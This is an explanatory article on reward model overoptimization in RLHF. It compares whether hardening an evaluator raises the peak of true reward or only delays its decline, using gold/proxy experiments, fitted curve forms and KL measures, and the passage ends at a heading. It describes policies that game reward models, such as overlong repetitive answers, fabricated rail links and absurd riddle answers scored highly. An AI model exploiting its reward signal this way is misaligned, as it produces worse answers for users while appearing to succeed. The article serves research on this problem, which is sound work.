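# Does a More Robust Reward Model Raise the Peak of True Reward or Only Delay Its Decline?

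## What is an overoptimization curve, and what does it mean to harden an evaluator?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The first model is called the policy, and the second is the evaluator, usually a neural network called a reward model. Because the evaluator only approximates what people want, optimizing hard against it tends to make the answers worse after a while, even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

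Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give an example of late-stage overoptimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. After 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning against a single reward model, a policy was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It correctly named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, but then repeatedly called it a major hub, said four times that travelers from around the world like to go there, and linked it to the city by two commuter rail lines that do not exist. Answers in such runs usually improve at first but later become "very long and highly repetitive". The reward model still gives these later answers good scores, while a much larger model standing in for human judgement gives them poor ones. Coste and colleagues suspect that their reward model had learned to associate length with quality and kept rewarding length regardless of content.

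Very long answers are a common symptom of overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who made the first systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention that such answers were a real problem in their other experiments. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that wrote at length about Caribbean travel but never gave the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for.

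### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by adding a final layer with a single output to a language model that already wrote summaries. The training data are comparisons in which a labeller picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. One reason for using comparisons, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that people are inconsistent when they give absolute marks. Labellers can produce comparisons faster by ranking several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), they ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

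To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper. It makes the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher scorer about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then minimizes the average of

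−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all comparisons, where y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller turned down. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, that pair costs 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the pair costs 2.13, and the next update pulls the two scores toward the right order.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The loss also provides no training signal where nobody compared any answers. A reward model can predict the labels in its dataset very well and still be badly wrong about text unlike anything in it, and optimization may lead a policy to produce such text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the reward model must stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will push the policy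 toward.

### Two ways to optimize against it

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. A larger n means a harder search. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 1 the output was a rambling answer about mussels, with n = 10 it was "A sponge", and with n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The evaluator scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, whereas a separate judge scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (at n = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, and the judge's score went back up to 0.55), so a clean curve requires averaging over many prompts.

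Researchers can estimate the average quality of the winning answer for every n up to N from one pool of N answers per prompt. They sort the pool by the evaluator's score and calculate how often each answer would win if they picked n of the N at random. The answer in place i from the bottom wins when it is picked and the other n − 1 picks all rank below it, which happens with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The estimate for each n is the average of the answers' quality, weighted by these probabilities.

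Policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the evaluator scores the finished answers. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that answers which scored better than expected become more probable, and answers which scored worse become less so. The updated policy answers the next batch, and so on for hundreds or thousands of steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, keeps each update small and uses an additional network to estimate the expected score. Newer variants such as GRPO and RLOO do without that network and compare each answer with others to the same prompt. Developers often subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy is really maximizing

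r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)]

Here π is the current policy, π_init is the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's answers is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the initial one. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to text the reward model saw in training.

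The two procedures put different pressure on an evaluator. Best-of-n can only pick from what the initial policy writes, while reinforcement learning can produce text that the initial policy would almost never write, like the paragraph of repeated hubs. Coste and colleagues also found that their best-of-n answers stayed shorter.

### The gold-and-proxy setup

Plotting true quality against optimization requires judging answers at every stage, and human judges are expensive and disagree with one another. The effects are small and a curve needs many points, so plotting one requires many labels. For their best-of-n curves, Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the researchers who worked with Stiennon agreed no more often.

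Gao and colleagues got round both problems by replacing the humans with a model. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a large reward model and freeze it. This is the gold model, and within the experiment its score counts as the true reward. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from the project of Ouyang and colleagues, so it had learned from real human comparisons.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the policy and let the gold model choose the winner of each. They made 100,000 such comparisons and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred.
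3. Train smaller reward models on those labels. These are the proxies, and they ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy learns which answer won, never by how much.
4. Optimize a policy against one proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. The gold model has no influence on this step.
5. Score the resulting answers with the gold model at many points along the way, and plot the gold reward against the amount of optimization.

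The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. Human preferences are presumably too complicated for any reward model to capture in full, and a small proxy similarly fails to capture all of a large gold model. The gold model is also learned and has its own errors.

Later experiments vary the original design. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with open models, took their gold model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback cheaply, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of two gold models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the purpose-built reward model with a cheap general-purpose language model, which supplies the training reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A stronger model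 that costs 20 times as much grades the policy every 20 steps. The cheap model was not trained on the stronger model's judgments, so the gap between them has a different origin from the gap in the original design.

The plot from step 5 is the overoptimization curve. Typically, proxy reward rises throughout, while gold reward rises at first, peaks, and then declines. The peak's height is the most gold reward the policy attains, and its location is the amount of optimization at which this happens. A flawed proxy does not always produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample: a proxy that overrates every answer by the same constant ranks them as the true reward does, so best-of-n under it produces no systematic decline.

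The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues subtract the initial policy's average score from every score. Each curve then starts at 0, and its height is the gain since the start of optimization. Percentage comparisons between peaks depend on this subtraction. Suppose the initial policy scores 4.8 on some gold model's raw scale, and two evaluators lead to peaks of 5.0 and 5.2. On the raw scale, the second peak is 4% higher. Measured from the starting point, the gains are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second is twice the first.

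### Kinds of hardening

Hardening an evaluator means changing it so that optimization can exploit it less. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a training method for reward models, distinguishes such changes from constraints on the policy. The drift penalty is a constraint on the policy, which keeps the policy away from the evaluator's mistakes without correcting them.

- A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, should pick up more of what makes an answer good and lean less on surface cues such as length.
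- More preference data covers more kinds of answers and breaks up coincidences in the sample. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the optimized policy's own answers, which puts labels where the policy has gone.
- An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes.
- Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which should smooth out the quirks of each.
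- Adversarial training looks for answers that the evaluator overrates and adds them to its training data as losers, so that the easiest exploits disappear before the policy can find them.
- Regularization adds a term or a constraint to the evaluator's training that discourages it from fitting accidents of the data. A related method isolates the part of the score that tracks length and discards it.
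- Altered rubrics apply where a language model grades against written criteria. The developer can add criteria that penalize known tricks, or, as Yang and colleagues do, drop a random part of the list at each training step so that no single criterion pays out every time.

For ensembles, much depends on how the scores are combined. Coste and colleagues tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance among the members. If four of five reward models score an answer at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, the mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the variance is 4, so the third rule gives 0 when λ = 0.5. A plainer answer that all five models score at 1.5 gets 1.5 under every rule. Optimization therefore favors the answer that one model overrated under the mean, but the plainer answer under the other two rules. None of the rules helps if all five models overrate the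 same answer.

### More reward, or the same reward later?

Hardening tends to move the peak of the curve outward, so the policy can move further before gold reward starts to fall. This may not improve the best policy that optimization can reach. Suppose that gold reward gains 1.0 before it starts to fall with the baseline evaluator, and that the peak comes at twice the distance with the hardened one. If the hardened curve also peaks at 1.0, the best policy is no better than before, although it takes more optimization to reach and to degrade. If the hardened curve peaks at 1.5, hardening has made a better policy achievable.

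Comparing the two curves at one late point cannot separate these cases. After the baseline's peak, the baseline policy gets worse while the hardened one keeps improving, so the hardened curve is higher at its own peak whether that peak is 1.0 or 1.5.

Delaying the decline is useful because developers outside the laboratory have no gold model to show where the peak is, and a slower decline gives them more room to misjudge when to stop. But a developer who already stops near the peak doesn't get a better policy from the delay, and one who keeps optimizing will still see the same decline later.

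## How would a raised peak look different from a delayed decline?

Two numbers describe how hardening moves the peak of an overoptimization curve. The stretch factor, c, is the hardened curve's peak location divided by the baseline's. The lift factor, h, is the hardened curve's peak height divided by the baseline's, with gold reward set to zero at the initial policy. In the earlier example, c was 2 because the hardened curve peaked at twice the baseline's distance, and h was either 1 or 1.5. Both curves must start from the same initial policy and use the same gold model, because two gold models may score in different units.

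### Four possible outcomes

A pure stretch leaves the height unchanged (h = 1) and moves every point of the curve outward by the factor c. The policy goes through the same gold rewards in the same order, but needs more optimization to reach each one. It is easy to build an evaluator that does this under best-of-n without being any better than the baseline. Such an evaluator could give a random half of the answers the lowest possible score and score the rest as the baseline does. Best-of-n would then choose among roughly n/2 answers, so the curve would reach about the same peak at twice the n.

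A higher peak (h above 1) means the best policy on the hardened curve has a higher true reward than the best policy on the baseline curve. The higher peak may come at a greater, equal or smaller distance than the baseline's peak.

Hardening may also remove the decline, so that gold reward keeps rising or levels off. The curve then has no peak location and c is undefined, but if the curve levels off, the height it reaches can still be compared.

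Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when best-of-n should behave this way. They rank the initial policy's possible answers by proxy reward and look at how true reward changes along the ranking. If true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking but falls at the top, the curve of true reward against the number of samples has a peak. If it rises at both ends, they conclude that more samples always help. If it falls at both ends, any optimization makes the policy worse, so the baseline's peak height is 0, at the starting point, and h has no value either.

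Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose an answer at position q in the proxy's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, has true reward q − q¹⁰ + 0.2q¹⁰⁰. This reward rises at both ends of the ranking. Its average under best-of-n is n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + 0.2n/(n+100), which climbs from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, drops to 0.18 at n = 200, and rises to 0.20 by n = 10,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold when true reward itself turns at most once along the ranking. Since a curve can fall and then recover, "peak height" has to mean the largest value anywhere on the curve, not just the first local maximum.

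The remaining outcome is a lower or slower curve, caused by excess caution. For example, taking the minimum over an ensemble also marks down good answers that a single member scores too low. Gold reward may then rise more slowly, peak lower (h below 1), or both. At the extreme, an evaluator that gives every answer the same score produces no optimization, so gold reward stays at zero and never declines. Judged only by how late the decline comes, this would be the most robust curve possible, even though the policy doesn't improve at all.

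### What a change of axis can alter

Researchers plot overoptimization curves against KL divergence, its square root, the number of samples, or the number of training steps. This choice strongly affects c but does not affect h.

Each point on a curve represents a policy, with its gold reward plotted against a measure d of how much it has been optimized. Replacing d with φ(d), where φ is any strictly increasing function, moves the points horizontally without changing their order or their gold rewards. If R(d) has its maximum H at d\*, the new curve R(φ⁻¹(x)) has the same maximum H at x = φ(d\*).

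Best-of-n sampling shows how far the peak's location can move. For n samples, Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n and take its square root as the distance d. Suppose the baseline curve peaks at d = 2 and the hardened model's curve peaks at d = 4.

| Axis | Baseline peak | Hardened peak | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
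| Number of samples, n | about 147 | about 24 million | about 164,000 |

All three rows describe the same two curves. The evaluator that throws away half the answers shows the reverse effect. It doubles n at the peak, but if the baseline peak is at n = 147, the d computed from n rises only from 2 to 2.17. A researcher who reports that hardening "delays overoptimization by a factor of two" tells the reader little without naming the axis.

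The argument requires a label that increases throughout the run. The best-of-n formula increases with n because its slope, (n − 1)/n², is positive for every n above 1. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence rose roughly monotonically with training steps, but leveled off when they applied a strong KL penalty. Once KL divergence stops rising, it is no longer a relabelling of training steps.

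Some changes of axis also need a separate φ for each curve. Converting from KL divergence to training steps is one example, because one evaluator may push the policy away from its starting point faster than another. The heights of the peaks stay the same whether or not the curves share a φ. A shared φ changes the ratio of the peaks' positions but keeps their order, while separate ones can also reverse the order.

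Statisticians call differences in the height of curves amplitude variation, and they call differences in horizontal position phase variation (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, 2015). Children's growth curves have both, because children differ in how tall they are and in when their growth spurts come (*Functional Data Analysis*, 2023). Changing the distance axis shifts a curve horizontally and keeps its heights, which *Regression Models Using Shapes of Functions as Predictors* (2019) calls a value-preserving warping. According to *Review of Clustering Methods for Functional Data* (2022), phase variation cannot be identified from curves that also vary in amplitude without prior knowledge of how each kind arises. For overoptimization curves, that knowledge has to come from the choice of a distance measure.

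Comparing peak heights requires measurements that reach the peak, and relabelling cannot reveal policies that nobody trained or sampled. Still, a censored curve, one that ends before its peak, is sometimes enough. If the hardened curve is still rising at the last measurement and is already above the baseline's peak, then h is greater than 1, whatever happens further out. If it is still rising but below the baseline's peak, the result could be a pure stretch, a higher peak or a lower one.

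### The two fitted forms

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves with two formulas, one for each method of optimization. They call the coefficients α and β. With a and b in their place, since β already denotes the drift penalty, the formulas are

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

In both, R is the gold reward. To find the peak of the best-of-n form, set its slope, a − 2bd, to zero. This gives

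d\* = a/(2b)

and substituting this back in gives the height

H = (a/(2b)) × (a − a/2) = a²/(4b)

The slope of the reinforcement-learning form is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d\* = exp(a/b − 1)

At that distance a − b ln d equals b, so the height is simply

H = b d\*

In both forms the slope decreases as d grows whenever b is positive, so each of these points is a maximum.

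The coefficients have different meanings in the two forms. In the best-of-n form, a is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of distance. In the reinforcement-learning form, a is the gold reward at d = 1, because ln 1 = 0, and the initial slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula therefore probably fails near the origin. They tried d(a − b ln(1 + d)), which has an initial slope of a, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(a − b d^γ), which adds a coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ, where the power law behaves much like the logarithm.

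The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 to test it, and it fit the new results. But the larger experiment extended the curve only from about d = 2.4 to d = 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they chose the formula after seeing all the data, and tested it by fitting the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checking the rest.

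### One shape per form

A pure stretch by c replaces d with d/c. In the best-of-n form this gives

(d/c)(a − b d/c) = d(a/c − (b/c²) d)

so the coefficients change from (a, b) to (a/c, b/c²). In the reinforcement-learning form, ln(d/c) = ln d − ln c, and the same substitution gives

(d/c)(a − b ln d + b ln c) = d((a + b ln c)/c − (b/c) ln d)

The new coefficients are ((a + b ln c)/c, b/c). For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 and has height 1.36. Doubling all distances (c = 2) gives a = 0.67 and b = 0.25, which moves the peak to d = 5.44 and leaves its height at 1.36.

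A fall in b is therefore poor evidence of a higher peak. A pure stretch by a factor of two divides b by four under best-of-n and by two under reinforcement learning, without changing how good the best attainable policy is. Gao and colleagues interpret a smaller b as a sign of a more robust reward model, which is reasonable if robustness means resistance to decline.

Now measure distance in units of the peak location, u = d/d\*, and gold reward in units of the peak height. Substituting d = u a/(2b) into the best-of-n form gives

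R/H = 2u − u²

For reinforcement learning, substitute d = u d\*. Since ln d\* = a/b − 1, the bracket a − b ln d becomes b(1 − ln u), and

R/H = u(1 − ln u)

Neither expression now contains the coefficients. All best-of-n curves with positive a and b therefore have the same shape and differ only in width and height. The same is true among reinforcement-learning curves with positive b. A single pair of values, c and h, therefore describes the difference between any two curves from the same family.

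Statisticians call such a family a shape-invariant model. *A Mortality Model for Multi-populations* (2020) gives the general form of each curve as θ₁ g((t − θ₂)/θ₃) + θ₄, where g is the common shape, θ₁ and θ₃ scale it vertically and horizontally, and θ₂ and θ₄ shift it. Overoptimization curves all start from zero distance and zero gain, so θ₂ and θ₄ are both zero. For two curves, h is the ratio of their θ₁ values and c is the ratio of their θ₃ values.

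This makes comparisons simple, but it assumes that the data follow these forms. In the best-of-n form, the whole gain is gone at exactly twice the peak distance, and in the reinforcement-learning form, at e ≈ 2.72 times that distance. Neither form can describe a hardened evaluator that leaves the rise unchanged and makes only the fall gentler. Neither can describe a curve that levels off, because both forms are straight lines that rise forever when b = 0 and must peak and fall when b is positive.

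Fitting the formula to a censored curve can therefore predict a decline that nobody has observed. Suppose that gold reward follows 1 − e^(−d), which rises toward 1 and never declines, and that a researcher measures it at d = 1 and d = 2. The best-of-n form that passes through both measurements has a = 0.83 and b = 0.20. It places a peak at d = 2.08, just beyond the last measurement, and predicts that the policy will have lost its entire gain by d = 4.16, where the true gain is 0.98. The fit will predict a decline for any curve that gets less steep as it rises.

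Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, avoid the problem by reading peak heights directly from the measurements, without assuming a shape for the curve. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they computed the average gold gain under best-of-n at a range of values of n up to 8,192 and took the largest. If the largest gain occurs at n = 8,192, it is only a lower bound on the peak. Taking the largest of several noisy averages also biases the estimate slightly upward. To reduce the noise, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and averaged over subsets of those answers.

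### Two evaluators with the same peak location

A baseline with a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n form peaks at d = 2 with height 1. Two hardened evaluators both move the peak to d = 4. Evaluator A, with a = 1 and b = 0.125, raises the peak height to 1²/(4 × 0.125) = 2. Evaluator B, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.0625, keeps it at 0.5²/(4 × 0.0625) = 1. The gold rewards along the three curves are as follows.

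| d | Baseline | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −8.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A has c = 2 and h = 2, and B has c = 2 and h = 1. Both peak at the same distance and have lost their whole gain by d = 8. At d = 6 both are at 1.50, compared with −3.00 for the baseline, even though A doubles the maximum gain and B leaves it unchanged.

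The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of maximum best-of-n scores obscures this difference because it gives the maximum as α/(2β), in both the preprint and the published version. That formula gives the peak's location, while its height is α²/(4β). A reader who used the caption's formula to calculate the height would get 2 for the baseline and 4 for both A and B, and would conclude that B doubles the attainable reward.

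A and B also differ at the start of their curves. A starts with the same slope as the baseline, and B starts with half that slope. At d = 1, which takes only about six samples per prompt, A is twice as high as B. B is below the baseline until d = 2.67, so a pure stretch makes an evaluator look worse early in optimization.

Early measurements are valuable because the peaks can be out of reach. A best-of-n peak at d = 4 needs 24 million samples per prompt. With 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used, the formula gives A a gain of 1.91, already above the baseline's peak of 1. B would be at 0.96 and still rising, so it would be too early to tell whether it would pass 1. Its low initial slope would suggest that it won't, but only if the curve keeps following the fitted formula. Comparing slopes, unlike comparing heights, also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Changing the axis in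 the same way for both curves preserves the ratio of their slopes, but if A moves the policy further per training step than B, plotting against steps changes that ratio.

An overly cautious evaluator fits the same scheme. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.05, gold reward also peaks at d = 4, with height 0.8. Here c = 2 and h = 0.8, so the decline comes later and the best policy is worse than the baseline's. But gold reward is higher than the baseline's beyond d = 3, so a researcher who compared only the final policies of two long runs would prefer this evaluator.

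### Later and higher at once

A raised peak and a delayed decline are not rival explanations of a single curve, since evaluator A has both. The height in the best-of-n form equals a d\*/2, half the initial slope times the peak location. Dividing the hardened curve's height by the baseline's gives

h = c × (hardened initial slope / baseline initial slope)

Under this functional form, if the initial slope stays the same, a later peak is also higher by the same factor. This is what happens in A. B halves the initial slope, which exactly offsets the gain from the delay, so its peak comes later but is no higher. A peak can be delayed without being raised only if the hardened evaluator is less effective from the first samples.

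Aouad and colleagues arrive at the same relation by a different route. They prove a limit on the average gain over the initial policy that M comparisons can support within a KL divergence of K. In their model the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The gain is then at most

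σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Plotted against d = √K, this limit is a straight line with slope σ√2 up to d = √(ln(1 + 2pM)), then a plateau. More data moves the start of the plateau outward and raises the plateau by the same factor without changing the slope, so c = h again. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and an evaluator that come within a constant factor of the limit. But the limit describes what the data could support, and an actual reward model's curve can lie well below it and can decline.

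For reinforcement learning the condition is slightly different, because a is the gold reward at d = 1. Curves with the same a all pass through that point, and a smaller b raises the curve beyond it and lowers the curve before it. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.5, reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.72 to 4.48, a stretch of c = 1.65, and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79, a lift of h = 1.32. If the baseline had peaked before d = 1, a small reduction in b would have lowered the peak while moving it outward. Gao and colleagues could use a single a for all their reward-model sizes in reinforcement learning, so in their fits a peak beyond d = 1 always rises when it moves later.

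## How should the amount of optimization be measured?

Researchers have measured the amount of optimization in several units. Changing the unit moves the peak of true reward along the horizontal axis without changing its height, so any claim about delay depends on the unit used.

A unit for comparing a baseline evaluator with a hardened one should have four properties, and no unit in use has all of them. It should not depend on the evaluator, because otherwise changing the evaluator also changes the unit. It should increase steadily as optimization continues, so that each value marks one stage of the run. It should mean the same thing for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, if the claim covers both. And it should be sensitive to outputs that are rare under the initial policy, because even a rare output can do serious damage if the evaluator overrates it.

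### KL divergence and its square root

KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)] over the optimized policy's answers. If a policy gives only answers from the better half of what the initial policy wrote, in the same proportions as before, each of those answers is twice as likely, so the KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives an answer the initial policy gave one time in a thousand has a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The formula includes only the two policies, so the evaluator affects the KL only by influencing the optimized policy.

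Gao and colleagues plot the square root of KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. If a policy answers "yes" half the time, moving it to 60% gives a KL of 0.020 nats from the original policy. Moving it twice as far, to 70%, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29, so doubling the move roughly doubles the square root.

Another reason to measure optimization by d = √KL is that, under a simple assumption, the highest achievable proxy reward grows linearly with d. Suppose the evaluator's scores for the initial policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation s. For any given KL, the policy with the highest average proxy reward multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is set by the KL, and rescales the total to 1. This raises the average score by s²/β and uses s²/(2β²) nats, so the gain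 is s√(2 KL), which is linear in d. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, proxy scores grew roughly linearly with d at large distances, although for best-of-n the line curved slightly and a linear fit worked poorly.

The same calculation shows why the penalty strength β is a poor measure of optimization. If a hardened evaluator's scores have half the spread of the baseline's, the same β stops the policy at a quarter of the KL reached with the baseline. The hardened run may then look safe only because its policy has moved less.

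### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the KL rather than measure it. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's answers that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n samples has rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which an answer at that rank has become more likely. The KL is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over winning answers. For the largest of n random ranks, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula used earlier:

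KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For a given n, the distance is the same for every evaluator, because the evaluator determines which answers rank highly but not how much more likely a high-ranking answer becomes.

The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, 8.4 at n = 12,500 (the largest n Coste and colleagues used), and 10.0 at n = 60,000 (the largest Gao and colleagues used).

The derivation assumes that the same answer never turns up twice, but language models do repeat answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the evaluator prefers 1. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most output 1 every time, which is a KL of 0.69 nats from the original model. The formula gives 5.9 nats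 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

The formula's error is small when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, the error is below 0.1 nats if every answer has a probability under one in 20 million, which is easily true of long free-form answers. The error can be much larger for short factual answers. If the answer the evaluator scores highest has a probability of 1%, the KL levels off at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 8.4 at n = 12,500. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" That prompt comes from the Alpaca instructions, which Coste and colleagues also used for their experiments, so some prompts in those experiments probably had a true KL well under 8.4.

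The formula's overestimate of KL hardly matters when both curves come from best-of-n, since the formula is then just another way of writing n. It matters when best-of-n is compared with reinforcement learning, where KL is estimated from samples. Beirami and colleagues call the published best-of-n curves conservative because the policies earned their reward at a smaller KL than the plots show. That is right while gold reward is rising, but once it is falling, the correction also means that the decline began at a smaller KL.

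A proposed improvement to the KL estimate uses the probability ε that the initial policy gave to the winning answer. It stays close to the formula when nε is far below 1, and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is far above 1. But this correction makes the estimate depend on the evaluator. At the same n, an evaluator whose favorite answers are common under the initial policy gets a smaller KL than one whose favorites are rare.

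### Estimating KL during training

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers sample answers from the current policy and compare their probabilities under it and the initial policy. Let ℓ be the log-ratio for one sampled answer, ln[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)]. The average of ℓ is an unbiased estimate of the KL, but it is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL never is. Coste and colleagues therefore average ½ℓ², an estimator from a note by John Schulman.

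Squaring removes the negative values but adds a bias. The average of ½ℓ² equals

½ (KL² + variance of ℓ)

For a policy that has barely moved, KL² is negligible and the variance is about twice the KL, so the estimate is accurate. In the bell-curve example above, the variance is exactly twice the KL at every distance, so the estimator returns KL + KL²/2, and its error grows with the square of the KL.

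| True KL (nats) | Estimate from ½ℓ² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 144 |

Suppose the baseline curve peaks at a true KL of 4 and the hardened one at 16. The stretch factor on the square-root axis is then 2. With these estimates, the peaks appear at 3.5 and 12, which gives a stretch factor of about 1.85.

The result depends heavily on whether ℓ is the log-ratio of a whole answer or of one token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, each of which is usually small. If 16 nats are spread evenly over 256 tokens, the longest answer that Coste and colleagues allowed, applying the same calculation to each token and adding the results gives 16.5 instead of 144. In their appendix on the calculation, they write the estimator as an average over samples x from the policy, but do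 not say whether x is a token or an answer.

Coste and colleagues' plots for reinforcement learning end at an estimated KL of 150. If x is a whole answer, the true KL at that point is at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of ℓ² is at least the square of the average of ℓ. If they summed over tokens, the true KL could be close to 150. They do warn that the KL scale of these plots differs from that of their best-of-n plots, because both the algorithms and the KL calculations differ.

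For whole answers, two policies with the same true KL can have different estimates. A policy with ℓ = 4 on every answer and a policy with ℓ = 0 on half its answers and 8 on the other half both have a true KL of 4 nats, but their estimates are 8 and 16. If a more robust reward model leads the policy to change a few kinds of answer drastically instead of changing all of them a little, the estimator will exaggerate how far the policy has moved.

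### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis

KL is a good measure of the amount of optimization when the policies being compared are optimized by the same method. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy had a lower KL at any given training step, so its peak would have come later on a plot of reward against steps. A reader of that plot might have wrongly concluded that the larger policy was more resistant to overoptimization.

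KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more before that reward declined. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a drift penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. One would expect this if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas random updates would make KL grow in proportion to the steps.

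"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much two algorithms have optimized. Changes to a policy that have nothing to do with reward, such as a new preference between two synonyms, still increase KL. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can transform a policy's behavior while adding little KL. So if true reward peaks at 10 nats under best-of-n and at 40 nats under reinforcement learning, that does not show that the reward model is more robust to reinforcement learning.

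### Training steps and proxy reward

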